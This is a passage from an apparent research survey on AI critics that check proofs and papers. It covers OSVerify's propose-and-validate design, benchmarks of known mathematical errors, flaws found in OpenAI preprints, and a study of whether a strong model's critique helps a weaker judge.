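Across seven benchmarks, a four-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.2%, compared with 65.9% for one rewarded only for correct choices. In a separate test with a larger model, removing the bonus for critique quality raised the share of correct choices that were based on unreliable critiques from 17% to 26%. Results also improved as Li and colleagues increased the number of human critiques from none to 12,000 while keeping the same 60,000 preferences.

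This suggests that human critiques contain useful information that preference labels lack. But a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned the critiques into lists of points and produced the labels for the second helper, so the gains combine human judgement with that model's abilities. The study measured reliability as agreement with human critiques, as judged by GPT-5.5, so a critic would get no credit for correctly noticing something that people had missed. It concerns preferences between whole responses, so it doesn't show how much human critiques would improve the labels of individual reasoning steps.

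Zheng and colleagues argue that human labels also limit how good a critic can become. As problems become more complex, people find it harder to distinguish a subtle error from a correct but unfamiliar step. If they mark the unfamiliar step as wrong, a critic trained on their labels will learn to penalise valid reasoning that they couldn't follow. More labels of the same kind would not correct this.

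The survey argues that this ceiling exists but does not measure where it lies. The ceiling probably applies mainly to mistakes that labellers share. If ten people each overlook different errors through carelessness, a critic trained on all their labels could become more reliable than any of them. But if all ten reject the same valid method because they have never seen it before, the critic will probably learn to reject it too.

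Zheng and colleagues propose that people should supervise automated tools instead of labelling steps unaided. Compilers and formal proof checkers would test the logic, while people judged whether the work served its purpose. For a program or a formal proof, this could remove many of the labellers' mistakes. For work that no such tool can test, developers would still have to rely on people, models or both. If all of them missed a flaw, the flawed work would be labelled correct in the training data.

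## Flaws found in work that experts had not faulted

Researchers can test whether a critic finds flaws that people miss by running it on work that has already passed human review and asking experts whether the flaws it reports are real. For *To Err Is Human*, experts examined 316 mistakes that a checker built on GPT-5 had reported in published machine-learning papers, and they confirmed 263 (83%). Most of the mistakes were minor. Referees probably don't check every formula in a paper, so the checker may have found mistakes they missed mainly because it checked more thoroughly.

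Mathematical proofs are a harder test, because one mistake can invalidate the whole result and sometimes only a few people know the subject well enough to notice it.

### Proposing errors and judging them separately

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a critic for proofs. It is meant for a mathematician who receives far more AI-written proofs than she can read, nearly all of them wrong. The critic should discard as many wrong proofs as possible while discarding at most a small, fixed share of the correct ones, such as 5%. The limit takes priority because correct proofs of open problems are rare and discarding one could be a serious loss.

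OSVerify has two parts, which can use the same language model. The error proposer searches the whole proof, then splits it in two, splits each half again, and searches every piece with the full proof still available. This gives up to seven searches. The proposer is meant to overlook nothing, so it raises many false alarms.

The error validator takes one proposed error at a time and labels it not real, minor, or substantial, meaning serious enough to invalidate the proof. It does this 16 times for each error. Suppose a proof has three proposed errors, which the validator labels substantial in 2, 5 and 15 of the 16 attempts. The proof's score is the highest of these, 15/16, and OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Using the highest makes sense because one serious error is enough to invalidate a proof.

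### Confirming an error is easier than finding it

The hopeful argument for planted errors relies on errors being easier to plant than to find. OSVerify instead relies on the fact that confirming an error is easier than finding it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares this design to a human referee, who first suspects a step and then checks whether it is wrong. It also cites evidence that models that fail to locate an error can often correct it once they are given its location.

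One problem in Hard2Verify, one of the test sets, concerns a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. A model's solution included the claim that every cut must run right across the large rectangle, because a cut that stopped short would create a point where three rectangles have a corner. Experts with doctoral-level training had marked the solution correct, but the claim is false. Suppose someone cuts a square in half horizontally and then cuts only the lower half vertically. The vertical cut stops at the centre of the square, where the two lower rectangles have corners and the upper one has only an edge. Almost anyone can see the error once they have this counterexample.

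When Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify, they found that five of the 42 solutions experts had marked valid, or about one in eight, were invalid. A human expert confirmed the corrected labels. Nie and colleagues don't say whether OSVerify helped them find the errors.

On FirstProof-Eval, a set of 94 solutions to research-level problems, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was better at judging individual proposed errors than whole solutions. Both tests used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that the model gives a higher rejection score to a randomly chosen bad solution than to a good one, or to a serious error than to a minor or imaginary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors, so it misordered about one pair in three in the first test and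 one in ten in the second.

The true gap may be smaller than the measured one. People labelled the whole solutions, but another model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled which of the proposed errors were substantial. If Astra and gpt-oss-120b make some of the same mistakes, the 0.90 is too high. Many of the proposed errors may also have been obviously false, which would make the second test easier for reasons unrelated to the asymmetry.

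### Labels from a reference solution

Nie and colleagues also trained the validator, using solutions from the Putnam competition and three other collections. They obtained the labels in three steps:

1. The proposer looked for errors in solutions already known to be valid or invalid.
2. Every error it proposed in a valid solution received the label "not substantial".
3. For invalid solutions, the proposer and the untrained validator could see a reference answer and any grading guidelines. The validator judged each proposed error five times. If at least three judgements called it substantial, that became the label, and otherwise the researchers discarded the example.

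Removing the examples that the untrained validator always got right left 1,687. Reinforcement learning then trained the validator on these, without the reference answers, and rewarded each verdict that matched the label.

Nobody planted these errors. The serious ones occurred naturally in the solutions, and the rest were minor flaws or the proposer's false alarms. OSVerify's success is therefore better evidence for automated labels than for planted errors. Like SCRIT, it still depends on reference answers and on knowing which solutions are valid.

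The five judgements mattered only moderately. When the researchers skipped them and relied on the solution as a whole being invalid, the trained critic rejected 84.8% of invalid solutions on Putnam100, a test of competition proofs, down from 89.6%. It lost at most 2.3 percentage points on the other two test sets. The rule for valid solutions has the same weakness as treating unedited originals as clean, and could do more harm in a dataset with as many mislabelled solutions as Hard2Verify.

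### How much reading the critic saves

The comparison method, voting, had gpt-oss-120b judge each whole solution 16 times and rejected the solution if enough verdicts were negative. The table shows the share of invalid solutions each method rejected when it could reject at most 5% of valid ones.

| Test set | Invalid and valid solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
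| Putnam100 | 58 and 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 163 and 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 59 and 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

OSVerify's advantage over voting doesn't come from extra computation. Raising the number of votes from 16 to 64 did not improve results on Putnam100, and OSVerify did better than voting when both used about the same amount of computation.

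These rates determine how much a mathematician has to read. Suppose a system writes 10,000 candidate proofs and 1 in 100 is valid. At the 5% limit, each method keeps 95 of the 100 valid proofs. Voting also lets through 61.6% of the 9,900 invalid ones, or about 6,100, so the mathematician reads about 65 proofs for each valid one. The general formula is

proofs read per valid one kept = 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *f*)],

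where *p* is the share of candidates that are valid, *r* is the share of invalid ones rejected and *f* is the share of valid ones rejected. With the Putnam100 rates, it gives:

- voting: 1 + (0.99 × 0.616) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 65;
- OSVerify: 1 + (0.99 × 0.296) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 32;
- OSVerify with the trained validator: 1 + (0.99 × 0.104) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 12.

Without a critic, a reader would have to check 100 proofs for each valid one. Reducing that number could save a lot of time, since Scientific American reported that experts would need days to check submissions to First Proof, the project whose problems FirstProof-Eval uses. But at the rates measured on those research-level problems, the reader would still have to check about 68, 45 and 40 proofs for each valid one, so the trained critic would save much less reading there than on competition problems.

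The Putnam100 results may also be flawed, because the valid solutions are official ones from the competition's archive, whereas language models wrote all the invalid ones. A validator could do well partly by being lenient towards the official style, much as a critic trained on planted errors could learn to detect traces of editing. Training raised the validator's score by 19 points on Putnam100, which resembles part of the training data, but by only 4 on FirstProof-Eval. It lowered the score by 1.5 on Hard2Verify, where models wrote every solution. Nie and colleagues explain the Hard2Verify result differently. They say the untrained validator was already confirming nearly every serious error the proposer found.

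The researchers chose each threshold on the same solutions they used for testing, which makes all the methods look a little better than they would in use. This doesn't seem to matter much for OSVerify. When they set the threshold on 100 other valid solutions, the untrained version of OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid Putnam100 solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones.

Critics of proofs, like Mahmud's circuit reviewers, can reject flawed work for the wrong reason. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 888 model-written proofs that experts had labelled. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55% for reasons that agreed with the experts' analysis. A wrong explanation does little harm if the critic is used only to decide which proofs to read, but it would inflate a count of the flaws the critic has found.

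### Errors in eleven OpenAI preprints

For tests on real research, Nie and colleagues replaced gpt-oss-120b with leading closed models. They ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It reported non-trivial mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed. OpenAI's internal models had missed these mistakes. The papers' main conclusions still held after corrections.

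The paper doesn't name the preprints or the experts, or say whether the experts were independent of the project. It also doesn't report how many complaints the experts rejected, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

Finding at least one real mistake in every paper is also less remarkable given how common mistakes appear to be. The checker in *To Err Is Human* reported an average of 5.9 mistakes per paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and experts who checked a sample found that most of the reported mistakes were real. The account of the preprints also gives no evidence that outside experts had read them closely and missed the mistakes. Perhaps no one had read them carefully before.

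Two other cases are closer to a comparison with human reviewers. OSVerify found mistakes in papers that leading mathematical journals had published or were considering, and the authors revised the papers. It also found a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Human reviewers had missed the mistake, and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had not found it either. This suggests the procedure can improve on a strong model's review, although a single case could be luck. Shurui Liu helped to write both this proof and the paper on OSVerify, so an outside replication would be valuable.

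We can learn little about training data from these finds. Nie and colleagues used their trained validator only on the benchmarks, so the research cases show what strong general models can find when a procedure makes them search thoroughly and check each complaint.

Mistakes in AI-written mathematics can be much more serious than those in the 11 preprints. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on unsolved problems. Nie and colleagues don't say whether their 11 preprints were among them. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. It also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while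 Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts.

### Mistakes that authors later corrected

To measure recall on research mathematics, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, built a benchmark of 109 known errors in 100 papers posted on the arXiv preprint server between 2023 and 2025. They looked for revised papers whose authors had noted a correction to a particular lemma, theorem or proposition, then gave critics the versions that still contained the errors.

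The errors vary widely in importance. One author corrected a calculation after a reader pointed out a mistake, and the main results didn't change. Another found that the proof of a lemma was wrong and no longer knew whether the paper's main result was true.

Barkallah and colleagues tested a critic that rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The critic checks each module separately, assuming the earlier results used in that module are correct, and then decides which of its objections matter. This makes it easier to notice when a proof uses an earlier result as if it were stronger than it is. In one competition solution, for example, an early step showed only that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. This result was then used to conclude that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies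 the first statement and not the second.

The critic, running on GPT-5.4 mini, still missed roughly 40% of the known errors in the arXiv papers when complaints from eight runs were pooled. An ordinary request to review the whole paper did somewhat worse. Both methods also raised several complaints per paper that matched no known error.

Those unmatched complaints give only an upper limit on false alarms. Suppose a critic makes six complaints about a paper with one known error, and one of them matches. Each of the other five could be a false alarm or a real error that the author never noticed or left out of the note. The critic's precision on that paper could be anything from one sixth to 100%.

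The recall of about 60% is uncertain too. A complaint counted as a match if it named the right lemma or theorem, even if it gave the wrong reason. The corrected versions of the papers were also public, so the model might have seen some of them in training.

A smaller benchmark in the same paper requires critics to give the right reason. It contains 16 AI-written proofs from First Proof and 24 errors taken from mathematicians' referee reports. A single run of the modular critic with the stronger GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its complaints were right. An ordinary review by the same model found 54% of the errors, and nearly the same share of its complaints were right.

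Barkallah and colleagues treat the referees' list of errors as complete, so they count every complaint that isn't on it as a false alarm. But the experts who labelled Hard2Verify missed errors, and these referees may have too.

### Flaws that critics and experts both miss

If a critic objects to work that a reviewer accepted, and an expert who examines the objection agrees with it, this shows that the critic can do better than the reviewer. The same reasoning applies to the "flawless" answers in which CriticGPT found problems.

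But researchers can't tell from confirmed finds how many flaws remain. Suppose reviewers find 20 flaws in a collection of proofs. A critic finds 15 of those and 10 more, and experts confirm every one. Together, the reviewers and the critic have found 30 flaws. With these same results, the critic's recall would be 83% (25 of 30) if no other flaws exist, but 19% (25 of 130) if another 100 do.

Benchmarks of corrected papers don't solve this problem because, like CriticGPT's set of natural bugs, they contain only errors that somebody noticed. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, for instance, collected 91 errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to have led to corrections or retractions. Error seeding avoids this selection, but it underestimated the number of bugs remaining in Mahmud's circuit designs.

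Requiring experts to confirm flaws also excludes some correct complaints. If a critic points out a real flaw but no expert can follow the objection, the experts will probably count it as a false alarm or leave it unresolved. The confirmed flaws are therefore ones that reviewers missed because they lacked time, attention or some piece of knowledge, not ones that no expert can judge.

Mathematics offers a partial way round this, because a formal proof checker can expose gaps that both people and AI critics overlooked. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Researchers could have critics and experts review ordinary written proofs first, then try to formalise them and count the gaps that neither group had reported. Although formalising research mathematics can take months or years, and a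 failed attempt doesn't always mean that the proof is wrong, this would measure some of the flaws that both groups miss.

### When a critique helps a weaker judge

A correct critique is useful only if the person or model receiving it can check it and does so. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied this in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), using models to both give and receive critiques. A strong model answered a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In one condition, the judge heard only the strong model defending its own answer. In the other, a second copy of the strong model also reviewed the answer and argued that it was right or wrong. Tests and hidden solutions provided the true verdicts.

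The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. The last column comes from a version without later speeches. It gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which the judge did some of its own checking, first with the answer alone and then with the critic's opening statement added.

| Critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge's own checking |
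|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 98% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 78% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 94% → 97% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Code | +1.4 points | 67% → 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 61% → 25% |

The critic clearly helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. In every pairing, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage alone was not enough to make the critic helpful. The critic also had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic claimed. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two, so the overall scores can't show how much each one matters.

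One programming problem illustrates the second condition. A solution had to decide whether a tree with *n* nodes could have subtree sizes that add up to *s*. It rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and accepted the solution. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a failing example with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, where the total must be at least 5. The judge changed its verdict after working through this example, which didn't require solving the original problem.

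In a problem given to gpt-oss-20b, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when *n* = 0. The judge wrote a table of checks in which the program handled that case specially, but the program had no such code and would have wrongly printed 4. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence, even though it was easy to check.

The study covers only five pairings. When the researchers simplified the Qwen3.5-35B judge's instructions, its gain shrank but remained significant. The judges were models, and people might check critiques more or less carefully. A single specific objection seems to have provided most of the benefit, since letting the two sides reply to each other made almost no difference in the successful pairings. In those pairings, the verdicts matched those based on the critic's opening statement alone at least 94% of the time.

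As models improve, critics will more often be right where the people they advise are wrong, so the judge's ability to check a criticism will matter more. A counterexample or the exact step that fails is much easier to use than a general warning. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about a high-profile result from OpenAI's release. The model called it "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. The warning may be right, but the quoted passage names no faulty step, so a mathematician would still have to search the whole proof for one.
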